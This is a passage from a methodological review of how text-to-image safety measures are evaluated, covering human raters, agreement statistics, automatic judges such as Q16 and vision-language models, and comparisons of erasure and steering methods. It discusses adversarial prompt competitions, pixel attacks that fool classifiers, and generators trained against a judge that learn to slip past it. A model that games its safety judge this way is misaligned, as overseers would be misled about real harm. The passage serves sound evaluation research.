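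The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition that Quaye and colleagues ran. Participants wrote harmless-sounding prompts that led image models to produce unsafe pictures, including pictures of Muslims drinking alcohol and a Jew eating a cheeseburger. Fourteen professional raters with safety training then checked about 1,500 submissions. Five of them checked each submission. The table compares the participants' labels with the professionals'. The last row covers how the prompt worked, and the others cover what was wrong with the image.

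| Label | Participants | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Unsafe combination of safe concepts | 164 | 47 | 9 | 1 |

The professionals confirmed most of the sexual images, about two thirds as many violent ones, and almost none of the stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences influence what they recognise as a stereotype. Agreement was just as poor on combinations, the row closest to themes like underage drinking. The professionals may still have called the unconfirmed images unsafe but explained the prompt in another way, so poor agreement doesn't mean they found those images harmless. The participants also knew what they had been trying to do.

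Training may make raters more consistent without making them more representative. Rastogi and colleagues found that the trained raters missed many of the biased images that the researchers' own varied pool of raters objected to, but missed fewer of the explicit and violent ones. The researchers had no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the training or the backgrounds caused the difference.

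### Hiding which model made the image

A rater's expectations can influence how doubtful images are counted. Suppose two models perform equally well, and each produces 100 images, 20 of them doubtful. A rater who knows which model has the safety measure might count 15 of the doubtful images from the model without it as inappropriate, but only 5 from the model with it. The safety measure would then appear to lower the rate of inappropriate images by ten percentage points. This can happen even when the rater is honest, if they expect the measure to work.

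Blinding prevents this by hiding the source of each image. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) used a small blind test to evaluate a method that steers a model away from a concept during generation, without changing its weights. Two annotators independently labelled 120 images per concept without knowing whether the steered or the unsteered model had made them. They answered only yes or no to whether the object was present. At the strongest setting, the share of images with glasses fell from 93.2% to 52.2%, with hats from 90.0% to 47.8%, and with smiles from 71.8% to 47.4%.

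Anyone could repeat this test cheaply, and the figures are believable partly because they are unflattering, with about half of the images still showing the object. Konovalova and colleagues present it as a limited check. They average the two annotators' answers without reporting how often the two agreed, which would be especially useful to know for smiles. They also avoided the harder questions about theme and harm.

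Blinding works less well if a safety measure leaves faces smeared or colours odd, because raters will soon recognise its images. It also doesn't remove the effect of the order in which raters see the images. Clifford and colleagues found that people's age estimates shift towards the age of the face they saw just before, and that this accounted for most of the systematic error. A teenager shown after several adults will look older than one shown after several children. Evaluators should therefore mix the images from all models and show them in a different random order to each rater.

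### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who answered at random would still agree on some images, so researchers usually correct for chance agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 images as follows.

| | Rater B: fits | Rater B: does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fits | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: does not fit | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 images, a raw agreement of 92%. The usual corrections have the same form:

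corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The corrections differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa assumes that random raters would give each answer as often as the real raters did. Here each rater says "fits" for 94% of the images, so they would agree by chance on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 of the images. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which most researchers would call poor.

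Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on difficult images. When most ratings fall in one category, it assumes that most images were easy, and here it estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91, which looks excellent.

Kappa and AC1 diverge when nearly all images fall in one class. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement then approaches 1, which leaves so little room between chance and perfect agreement that eight disagreements lower kappa sharply. AC1's estimate of chance agreement approaches 0, so the same eight disagreements barely lower AC1.

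Both raters counted 94 images as fitting the theme, so the inappropriate rate is the same whichever rater's labels one uses. But they both rejected only two of the ten images that at least one of them rejected. The low kappa therefore matters to anyone who wants to know which images did not fit the theme.

Erasure experiments tend to produce lopsided results, because most images from an unedited model may fit the theme while few do after a successful erasure. If the same raters also judged 100 images from an edited model and produced the mirror image of the table, with 90 joint rejections and 2 joint acceptances, kappa would again be 0.29. Pooling all 200 images would balance the classes and raise kappa to 0.84, even though the raters' answers would be the same.

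Published scores show the same effect in a milder form. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators agreed on 89.6% of labels in one task and 95.6% in another, but kappa rose only from 0.719 to 0.776. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 63% in the first task and 80% in the second. A single score, such as the 0.73 among the experts who labelled images for the TwoHamsters benchmark, is therefore hard to interpret without the table of counts used to calculate it.

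The timing of the calculation also matters, because agreement before annotators discuss their labels is a better guide to how two new raters would do. Kireev and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.98 for whether a picture contains a child, and conclude that the task depends little on personal opinion. They appear to have calculated it after discussion, since the 63 disagreements in 10,000 pictures that remained after the two annotators had talked give almost exactly that value. Their agreement before the discussion must have been lower.

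### Majority votes and the spread of opinion

When several people judge each image, researchers often keep only the majority verdict. This gives developers the single answer per image that they need to calculate a rate or decide whether to block something. It also removes some careless mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time.

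That calculation assumes there is a right answer. When people disagree because they have different values, a vote only shows which view was more common among the raters who took part. If two of five raters object to every image a model produces, a majority vote gives an inappropriate rate of 0%, the same as for a model whose images nobody objects to. In Adversarial Nibbler, at least one trained rater saw a stereotype in 150 images, but a majority vote would have counted only 3 images as containing stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues reported all the levels of agreement for this reason.

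Reporting the full spread of raters' opinions also has drawbacks. It requires more raters, it can give a careless answer the same weight as a considered objection, and developers still have to choose a threshold.

Whether to use a majority vote or the spread of ratings depends on the question. A majority vote works for deciding whether an object is present, because a bottle is either in the picture or not. It also works for deciding whether an image fits the theme, once written rules set the age limit and the treatment of toys, as long as the researchers report unresolved images separately. For judging harm, the spread is the more honest result, especially for a theme such as Muslims with alcohol, where a majority of raters could outvote the people the image concerns.

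### What a human evaluation has to report

Another team could repeat a human evaluation if the researchers published the following:

- The exact question and the rules for doubtful cases, including the age limit, the country whose laws apply, how to count possible toys and unidentifiable drinks, and whether raters could answer "unsure".
- What raters saw, and in particular whether they could read the prompt.
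- The prompts, seeds and number of images for each model, including the unedited one.
- Who the raters were, how many judged each image, and what training they had. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, is frank about this: its twelve raters were unpaid student volunteers from the researchers' own group.
- Whether raters knew which model had made an image, and how the researchers ordered the images.
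- How the researchers detected careless raters. Rastogi and colleagues mixed in five plainly harmless images, such as a photograph of a dog. Since a rater who called everything harmless would pass that check, they also looked closely at anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times.
- The table of answers for each model, with agreement from before any discussion and the name of the measure.
- How individual answers became a verdict, and preferably the individual answers themselves, so that others can apply a different threshold.

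## Automatic judges checked against people

People can label a few thousand images, but many tests are larger. Generating ten images for each of 4,703 prompts produces 47,030 images, and comparing six methods requires six times as many. Most researchers therefore use software to classify images as inappropriate. The standard choice is a pair of free programs, Q16 and NudeNet. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) still used both in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, on images from newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5.

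### How Q16 and NudeNet work

Q16 uses CLIP, the model behind the CLIP score. CLIP converts a picture or a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to pictures and sentences that belong together. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, turned it into a judge. They wrote one sentence for images about something positive and one for images about something negative, and had CLIP convert both. A training program then adjusted the numbers in these two embeddings, leaving CLIP itself alone, until images that people considered immoral lay closer to the negative embedding and images they considered moral lay closer to the positive one. Q16 compares each new image with the two embeddings and picks the closer. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings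 point in the same direction:

similarity = (image embedding · text embedding) ÷ (length of image embedding × length of text embedding)

The moral ratings came from 2,716 people. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as bad examples and the 712 with an average above 3.5 as good ones, leaving out the 1,267 in between. Q16 correctly classified 96.3% of the images held back from training, but this figure applies only to images with clearly low or high average ratings. Many pictures of teenagers with something that might be a gun would presumably fall in the middle.

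Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures of objects and animals, and it flagged 40,501 of them. The flagged pictures most often showed gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and hundreds showed ticks and spiders. The researchers note that such pictures may be suitable for training an object classifier, and they want a person to check whatever Q16 flags. Studies that count every flagged image as inappropriate skip this check.

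Q16's sensitivity to objects is a problem for themes about minors. If a safety measure turns a teenager with a revolver into an adult with one, Q16 may flag both images and show no improvement. It may also pass a cheerful picture of a child with a glass of wine, because nothing in the scene looks cruel or degrading.

NudeNet is the name of two programs, a detector and a classifier. The detector marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researcher decides which parts count and how high the score must be. The classifier assigns a single label to the whole image. Neither program detects weapons or alcohol.

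Researchers usually count an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. This catches more inappropriate images than either program would alone, but it also produces more false alarms. If each program independently flags 5% of harmless images by mistake, the pair will flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or almost 10%. Because NudeNet detects nudity, it would add little except false alarms to a test of underage drinking.

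### Same tools, different settings

NudeNet results from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can differ in the confidence threshold they use and the body parts they count. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 0.45, while other researchers use 0.6, so a body part detected with a confidence of 0.5 counts only under the lower threshold. Some counts include feet and armpits, so a picture of someone walking barefoot can add to the total. Jain and colleagues keep the detector and threshold fixed when comparing methods, so their own results are at least comparable with each other.

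Versions of Q16 also differ. Schramowski and colleagues analysed ImageNet with one version of CLIP, but the Q16 program they published uses a larger version by default. For the ImageNet analysis, they also restricted the bad training examples to images rated below 1.5, to make the classifier more reliable. A paper that reports only the use of Q16 therefore doesn't identify the CLIP version or the training examples.

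Researchers also differ in what they count. Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and reported two rates. For the unedited FLUX.1 Dev model, Q16 or NudeNet flagged 24.7% of the images, but 54.0% of the prompts produced at least one flagged image. The second rate helps estimate what a persistent user could obtain, but it is more sensitive to false alarms. If 5% of harmless images were wrongly flagged and the mistakes were independent, a prompt that produced ten harmless images would have a 40% chance of counting as a failure.

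### Tests against human labels

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared automatic judges with human labels. They searched a collection of web images and the Lexica gallery of generated images for 158 unsafe keywords, and three of the researchers labelled the results. After they discarded blurred and unclear images, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were labelled unsafe. They sorted the images into 11 categories from the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. The three labellers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.47, so people might also disagree about some of the images that the automatic judges appeared to get wrong.

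The researchers scored each judge by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the results on generated images for the four categories in which weapons, drugs or alcohol are most likely to appear. GPT-4V was OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, a chatbot that could answer questions about pictures. The last column shows the score a judge would get by flagging every image, calculated from the numbers of safe and unsafe images in each category.

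| Category | Relevant examples | Q16 | GPT-4V | Flagging every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Gun violence, mass shootings | 0.612 | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Illegal activity | Drug use | 0.497 | 0.701 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | Drug and alcohol abuse | 0.521 | 0.613 | 0.382 |
| Health | Substance abuse, smoking cessation | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.691 |

Q16 scored lower than the imaginary judge that flags everything in three of the four categories, and GPT-4V scored lower in one. An F1 of about 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a judge can measure anything. The lower scores don't make Q16 and GPT-4V worse than the imaginary judge, because F1 gives no credit for passing harmless images, and a judge that flags everything would report a rate of 100% for every model. The scores cover whole categories, so a judge could do better or worse on guns alone.

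Q16 did better on real violent images, scoring 0.693, where flagging every image would have scored 0.565. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to appearance, since many generated images resemble paintings or consist of several small pictures in a grid, while Q16 was trained on real photographs. To check this, the researchers took 17 real images that Q16 or one of two nudity classifiers had recognised as unsafe, and made versions in the style of an oil painting and versions in a grid. Recognition generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. A safety measure that makes a model's images more painterly could therefore lower the number flagged as unsafe even if just as many of them show guns.

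Judges can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. A model that produced no hateful images could therefore appear to produce them 17% of the time when judged by Q16 and 43% when judged by GPT-4V. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary pictures, because the safe images in UnsafeBench came from searches for unsafe keywords and are unusually hard to judge.

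Qu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.665 for Q16 and NudeNet together. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the same pair scored 0.88 on 700 images from familiar categories such as violence, self-harm and nudity, but 0.61 on 300 images of propaganda, copyright infringement and political content. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that anyone can download, scored 0.94 on the first set and 0.89 on the second.

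The gap between 0.665 and 0.88 shows how much a judge's score depends on the test images. F1 for the same judge changes with the share of unsafe images and the difficulty of the safe ones. A judge trained on one collection may also do poorly on another. Qu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their own images that scored 0.859 on held-back images from the same collection but 0.365 on the photographs used to train Q16. Neither study tested combinations such as a child and a drink, so we can't assume that even the score of 0.89 applies to them.

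### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer a question in ordinary words, so it suits themes better than a classifier with fixed categories. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a list of ten categories, told it to check the image for each, and asked for a single yes or no.

The choice of judge changed their results considerably. They tested SafetyDPO, a method that fine-tunes a generator on pairs of safe and unsafe images, on the generator SDXL. Judged by Q16 and NudeNet, the inappropriate rate fell from 58.0% to 46.5%, a relative reduction of 20%. Judged by Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 84.2% to 48.5%, a relative reduction of 42%, about twice as large.

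Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, asked the judge a more specific question. They collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, and people wrote down which visible elements made the resulting images risky. The judge, a small version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, receives an image and the written reason and answers whether the two match. The researchers call this reason-driven detection. The table gives the percentage of images that each judge classified correctly.

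| Judge | Weapons and conflicts | Drug crimes | Illegal trade | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 21.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given the category's definition | 77.2 | 84.3 | 2.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given the written reason | 96.2 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 91.8 |

The last two rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from the question. With only a general definition, the model has to work out what illegal trade looks like and apply its own standard of what is unsafe. With the reason, it only has to look for something like cash changing hands in a dark alley. For underage drinking, an evaluator could ask whether someone who looks under 18 is holding or drinking alcohol. The model would still have to judge the person's age and guess whether the drink is alcoholic.

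However, the 91.8% measures only how many risky images the judge catches, not how often it flags harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues describe it as accuracy on risky images, and their other results suggest that the test contained no harmless ones. For example, a nudity detector scored 0.1% on pictures of political figures, although it would have been credited for any harmless picture it didn't flag. On a test with only risky images, a judge that always answered yes would score 100%.

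Several other weaknesses affect vision-language judges:

- The wording of the question matters. GPT-4V's overall F1 in UnsafeBench was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues simply asked whether an image was safe, 0.68 when they added definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to forget its own definition.
- Some judges are stricter than people. Lei and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini decide whether images respected a user's stated limits. It agreed with the majority of three experts in 84.2% of 120 cases, and in the others tended to flag doubtful images that the experts had passed. The researchers consider this desirable. It may be in a filter, but in a measurement it adds false alarms.
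- A model may refuse to answer. Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe", on the grounds that the image must have triggered the model's safeguards. An evaluator who discards refusals would get a different rate.
- A larger model is not always a better judge. With the written reasons, the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters averaged 91.8%, 76.5% and 89.5%.

### Few categories fit

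Most of these judges have a category for weapons or violence, but categories for alcohol and minors are less common. T2I-RiskyPrompt's 14 categories include weapons and drugs, but none is specifically for alcohol or age. The ten categories that Lei and colleagues gave to Qwen3-VL-8B include violence and illegal activity, but do not name weapons, alcohol or minors. UnsafeBench lists alcohol abuse as an example of self-harm and mentions children only as victims of abuse. LlavaGuard has no category for age either. The commercial services that Qu and colleagues described in 2024 also had no category for alcohol or minors. Google's SafeSearch covered adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, and Microsoft's image moderation service covered adult and racy content.

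A judge with such categories may still flag an image of a child with a rifle, but it would file the image under violence, along with images of adult soldiers. Its count could then fall because a safety measure removed the rifles, without showing the evaluator whether the model still draws armed children as often as armed adults. For themes about minors, evaluators have to write their own question for a vision-language model and check its answers against human labels for that theme.

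### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can correct the rate. Sensitivity is the share of inappropriate images that the judge flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of harmless images that it passes. The flagged images consist of the inappropriate ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

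observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose we generate 1,000 images with each of two safety measures, A and B. The automatic judge passes 99% of the harmless images from each set, but it flags 70% of the inappropriate images from A and only 50% of those from B.

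| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 40% |
| Inappropriate images flagged | 210 | 200 |
| Harmless images flagged | 7 | 6 |
| Observed rate | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Inappropriate images missed | 90 | 200 |

Before correction, Method B looks slightly better, although it produces a third more inappropriate images. The corrected rates put the methods in the right order, with (0.217 − 0.01) ÷ 0.69 = 30% for the other method and (0.206 − 0.01) ÷ 0.49 = 40% for Method B.

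Sensitivity could easily differ in this way. Method B might make the images more painterly, the guns smaller or the children's faces less distinct. An evaluator who checked only the flagged images would not notice, because about 97% of the flags are correct for both methods. People therefore also have to label a random sample of the images that the judge passed, separately for each method and for the unedited model.

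If a judge does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, the observed rates rank the models correctly but can still misstate the relative reduction. For example, if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and a safety measure cuts the true rate from 40% to 4%, the observed rate falls from 42% to 13.2%, which is a reduction of 69% instead of 90%. False alarms make up a small part of the 42% but most of the 13.2%. Without false alarms, the constant sensitivity would cancel out and the relative reduction would be correct.

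The correction becomes unreliable when the observed rate is close to the false alarm rate. For the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, both were about 9%, so the formula gives a true rate of zero, whatever the sensitivity. If the false alarm rate were 7% and the sensitivity 0.8, the true rate would be 2.7%. If it were 11%, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible and would show that the false alarm estimate didn't fit these images.

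Correcting for a poor judge also magnifies other errors. With GPT-4V's results for hateful images, the divisor is 0.856 + 0.575 − 1 = 0.431, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 2.3 points in the corrected rate.

### Training against the judge

The correction assumes that someone has measured the judge's sensitivity on the images in question. That measurement is especially important when developers train a safety measure against the same classifier that later scores it. Training rewards the model whenever the classifier passes an image, whether the model left out the gun or drew it in a way the classifier fails to recognise. Both lower the score equally, so training may produce some of each.

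Suppose an unedited model has a true rate of 40% and the classifier catches 80% of the inappropriate images without any false alarms. The observed rate is 32%. After training, the true rate is 30%, but the classifier now catches only 40% of the inappropriate images, so the observed rate is 12%. The paper would report a reduction of 63%, when the true reduction was 25%.

Qu and colleagues took images that each judge had classified correctly and searched for pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, that would reverse the classification. Under the most effective attack on Q16, it still classified only 0.1% of the generated images correctly. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, classified 59% correctly under the same attack. Training a generator differs from changing the pixels of a finished image, but both can exploit a classifier's weaknesses if its output guides the process.

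The overlap between training and scoring can also be indirect. In the study by Lei and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote prompts for the training data and predicted which content 1,000 simulated users would accept. It then scored how well the finished system respected such users' limits. The system may have learned to match GPT-4.1-mini's predictions of what people find offensive, which would raise its score. This can't explain the whole improvement, because Q16 and NudeNet, which had no part in creating the training data, also recorded a fall from 58.0% to 9.6% for SDXL under the strictest user profile.

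Using a different judge for the final score is therefore a sensible precaution if it makes different mistakes. Q16, LLaVA and the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion all use CLIP to interpret images, so they may misjudge the same ones.

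## Comparisons of safety measures on broad harm categories

The choice of prompts shapes every comparison of safety measures, because even a perfect classifier can only count the inappropriate content that the prompts elicit. Most researchers use Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a collection of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published with Safe Latent Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues also introduced the usual procedure of generating ten images per prompt and classifying them with Q16 and NudeNet.

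### Where the I2P prompts come from

I2P covers seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues described these with 26 keywords and phrases, searched Lexica for each one, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images. This gave them at most 6,500 prompts, of which 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates. Some prompts belong to several categories.

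Lexica's search matches keywords to images rather than to the wording of prompts, so each prompt entered I2P because of the images Stable Diffusion had generated from it. This helps explain why only 1.5% of the prompts score as toxic, although many produce inappropriate images. It also means that I2P reflects Stable Diffusion's weaknesses. Another generator may interpret the same prompts differently, so a lower rate of inappropriate images on I2P doesn't necessarily mean that generator is safer on other prompts.

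Weapons, alcohol and minors do not have their own categories. A picture of a teenager with a gun might fall under violence or illegal activity, whose results also cover many unrelated pictures. The category labels are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues reviewed them by hand, found significant inconsistencies, and had experts relabel the images.

### The average and the worst prompt

Schramowski and colleagues report two figures for each category. Inappropriate probability is the share of all images that are inappropriate. Expected maximum inappropriateness is the share of inappropriate images to expect from the worst of 25 prompts. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing 25 prompts at random, recording the highest share of inappropriate images for any one prompt, and averaging the recorded shares.

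The table shows both figures, in percent, for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Negative prompts are a standard feature of the program. They replace the no-prompt noise estimate with one based on a list of unwanted words, so guidance pushes the image away from those words.

| Category | Rate, unedited | Rate, negative prompts | Rate, strongest Safe Latent Diffusion | Worst of 25 prompts, unedited | Worst of 25 prompts, strongest Safe Latent Diffusion |
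|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 9 | 97 | 53 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 9 | 94 | 57 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 14 | 89 | 68 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 7 | 97 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 12 | 6 | 91 | 36 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 28 | 13 | 100 | 67 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 6 | 94 | 43 |
| All | 39 | 18 | 9 | 96 | 60 |

The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut the average rate by 77% but the figure for the worst prompt by only 38%. Evidently, a minority of prompts still produced mostly flagged images. If all the prompts about underage drinking were in that minority, the average would hardly show it.

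The expected maximum depends on how many prompts the imagined user tries. If a safety measure fails on 5% of prompts, a user who tries 25 prompts has a 72% chance of hitting at least one failure, and a user who tries 100 has a more than 99% chance. False alarms also affect the maximum more than the average. Q16 may flag every image from one harmless but gloomy prompt, which then counts as the worst prompt.

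### Ten methods under the same conditions

Chen and colleagues presented a much broader comparison at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The latest version covers 13 configurations of ten methods, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an appendix adds three more methods. The researchers combined I2P with three smaller prompt sets: 500 posts from 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica, and 30 prompts made by inserting different phrases into a fixed template. Each configuration generated between one and twenty images per prompt, for a total of 8,015 images.

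Three experts labelled the unedited model's images for nudity, violence and horror by majority vote, and found at least one of these themes in 42% of the images. Horror was the most common, at 21.5%, followed by nudity at 16.0% and violence at 11.0%. The researchers counted self-harm as violence and left out hate and extremism, because a picture rarely shows hate or extremism clearly without context. A cheerful image of underage drinking would fit none of the three themes.

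On I2P alone, the experts judged 41% of the images unsafe, close to the 39% that Schramowski and colleagues obtained from Q16 and NudeNet. The similar totals are weak evidence that people and programs agree, since they could have flagged different images.

Among images from prompts that Google's Perspective tool scored as highly toxic, 74% were safe. However, about 1,500 of the roughly 1,650 images in this group came from 4chan prompts. The published percentages imply that about half of the remaining 150 images were unsafe, about the same share as for less toxic prompts. The low rate of unsafe images in the highly toxic group therefore seems to reflect the kind of text people post on 4chan.

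In the main comparison, every method had to suppress the same 14 words, including "weapons". Methods that learn from images received 600 images made with those words. A vision-language model classified the results because its labels had matched the experts' labels most closely. It detected 95% of the images that the experts had labelled as horror, while a classifier called MHSC detected 16%.

Besides negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion and four of the erasure methods described earlier (ESD, UCE, CA and SALUN), the comparison includes four other methods:

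- AU (AdvUnlearn) retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts that try to bring the concept back.
- MACE uses unsafe images to find where a concept appears in the picture and suppress it there.
- SelfD learns from safe images how to steer away from the concept.
- SPM adds a small component that has little effect on prompts far in meaning from the concept.

The table gives the relative reduction on I2P, in percent. In the first three columns of figures, each method had only one theme to suppress. ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains the other layers.

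| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 91 | 97 | 83 | 81 |
| Negative prompts | 83 | 95 | 74 | 74 |
| AU | 72 | 94 | 45 | 71 |
| SALUN | 81 | 76 | 36 | 62 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 67 | 88 | 68 | 60 |
| SelfD | 73 | 61 | 36 | 58 |
| MACE | 65 | 57 | −14 | 33 |
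| CA | 47 | 79 | 27 | 28 |
| UCE | 65 | 65 | 5 | 23 |
| ESD-x | 42 | 40 | 17 | 10 |
| SPM | 8 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| ESD-u | 64 | 18 | 2 | 6 |

The order in the last column stays the same when all four prompt sets are combined, although individual results vary widely. MACE, for example, removed 67% of the unsafe images from the template prompts but only 10% of those from the 4chan prompts.

Measures that steer the image during generation did best, but the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion also made ordinary pictures noticeably worse. Erasure methods would probably have done better with more careful tuning. Chen and colleagues used the general settings that each method's inventors recommend, and suspect that the best settings differ by concept. ESD-u removed 64% of nudity when that was its only target, but only 6% of unsafe images when it had to suppress all 14 words. The ranking is therefore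 a better guide to how each method performs at its recommended settings than to what it can achieve.

Horror was the hardest theme for most erasure methods, and MACE increased it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to horror's dependence on mood and atmosphere, whereas nudity and violence usually involve something concrete, such as blood. The elements of underage drinking, a minor and alcohol, are also concrete, but only their combination is objectionable, so results for nudity or horror may not reliably predict how well a method reduces it.

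The methods also differ in computing time. Training on a single graphics processor took about ten hours for AU and about two minutes for UCE. Safe Latent Diffusion needed no training, but took roughly 40% longer to generate each image than the retrained models.

Filtering the training data did poorly in the same test. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training images, produced only 2% fewer unsafe images overall than version 1.4, and 14% more on the template prompts. On I2P, its nudity fell by only 12%, while Gandikota and colleagues measured a drop of almost half in exposed body parts for version 2.0. The two tests used different model versions and judges.

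Newer steering methods adapt to each image. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a small network that monitors each image as it forms and adjusts the strength of the intervention, leaving the generator unchanged. NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service supply part of the training reward, so a convincing test would need a different evaluator.

### Weapons inside the violence category

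A small experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why a good result for violence may not extend to weapons. They used one word at a time as a negative prompt and measured the effect on prompts about related words. The table gives the relative reduction in percent.

| Prompts about | Suppressing "violence" | Suppressing "weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100 | 13 |
| Fights | 74 | 0 |
| Corpses | 89 | 63 |
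| Weapons | 70 | 100 |
| Blood | 39 | 17 |

Suppressing "violence" removed 70% of the unsafe images from prompts about weapons. Judging from the percentages, each row is probably based on only about 20 images, so the exact values are uncertain. But the gap between 70% and 100% makes sense, because many pictures of weapons, such as one of a teenager posing with a rifle, show no violence.

The researchers used these results to shorten their list of words for violence to "violence" and "blood". Negative prompts with the short list removed 87% of violent images on I2P, compared with 95% for the full list. A developer might reasonably accept that difference without noticing that the short list no longer includes words for weapons.

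### Rewriting the prompt

Another option is to change the prompt. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the generator first generates an image from the user's prompt. A small vision-language model then processes the image and the original prompt, and either accepts the image or rewrites the prompt for another attempt. This can happen up to three times. Because the method needs no access to the generator's weights, it also works with commercial models such as DALL·E 3.

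The researchers compared the measure with others on 50 prompts from each of the six I2P categories other than hate. The table shows the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Measure | All six categories | Violence | Illegal activity | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 43 | 40 | 63 |
| Negative prompts | 27 | 23 | 17 | 39 |
| ESD | 24 | 24 | 19 | 27 |
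| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 18 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| One rewrite | 18 | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| Up to three rewrites | 13 | 12 | 10 | 17 |
| Up to three rewrites with medium Safe Latent Diffusion | 8 | 6 | 5 | 12 |

Rewriting did better than any other single measure, and combining it with Safe Latent Diffusion did better still. The ranking of the older measures depends on the category and the prompts. ESD left slightly fewer sexual images than the strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion, but more images of violence and illegal activity. On the template prompts that Chen and colleagues used, ESD lowered the rate only from 72% to 70%.

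The result for rewriting is less impressive because Jeon and colleagues scored the method with Q16 after rewarding the vision-language model during training for images that Q16 passed. They added MHSC as a second judge, but it builds on CLIP, as Q16 does.

The other problem is that the model usually went on rewriting the prompt until it reached the limit. After three rounds, it had accepted an image in only 15% of cases. The average match between the images and the users' original prompts, measured with the vision-language model BLIP, fell from 0.233 after one rewrite to 0.212 after three. A larger version of the rewriting model accepted an image in 89% of cases and kept the match at 0.239, but 16% of its images were still inappropriate, compared with 13% for the small one. The small model may therefore have produced fewer inappropriate images partly because its rewrites moved away from what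 the user wanted.

### OPSD-Erase on an old and a recent generator

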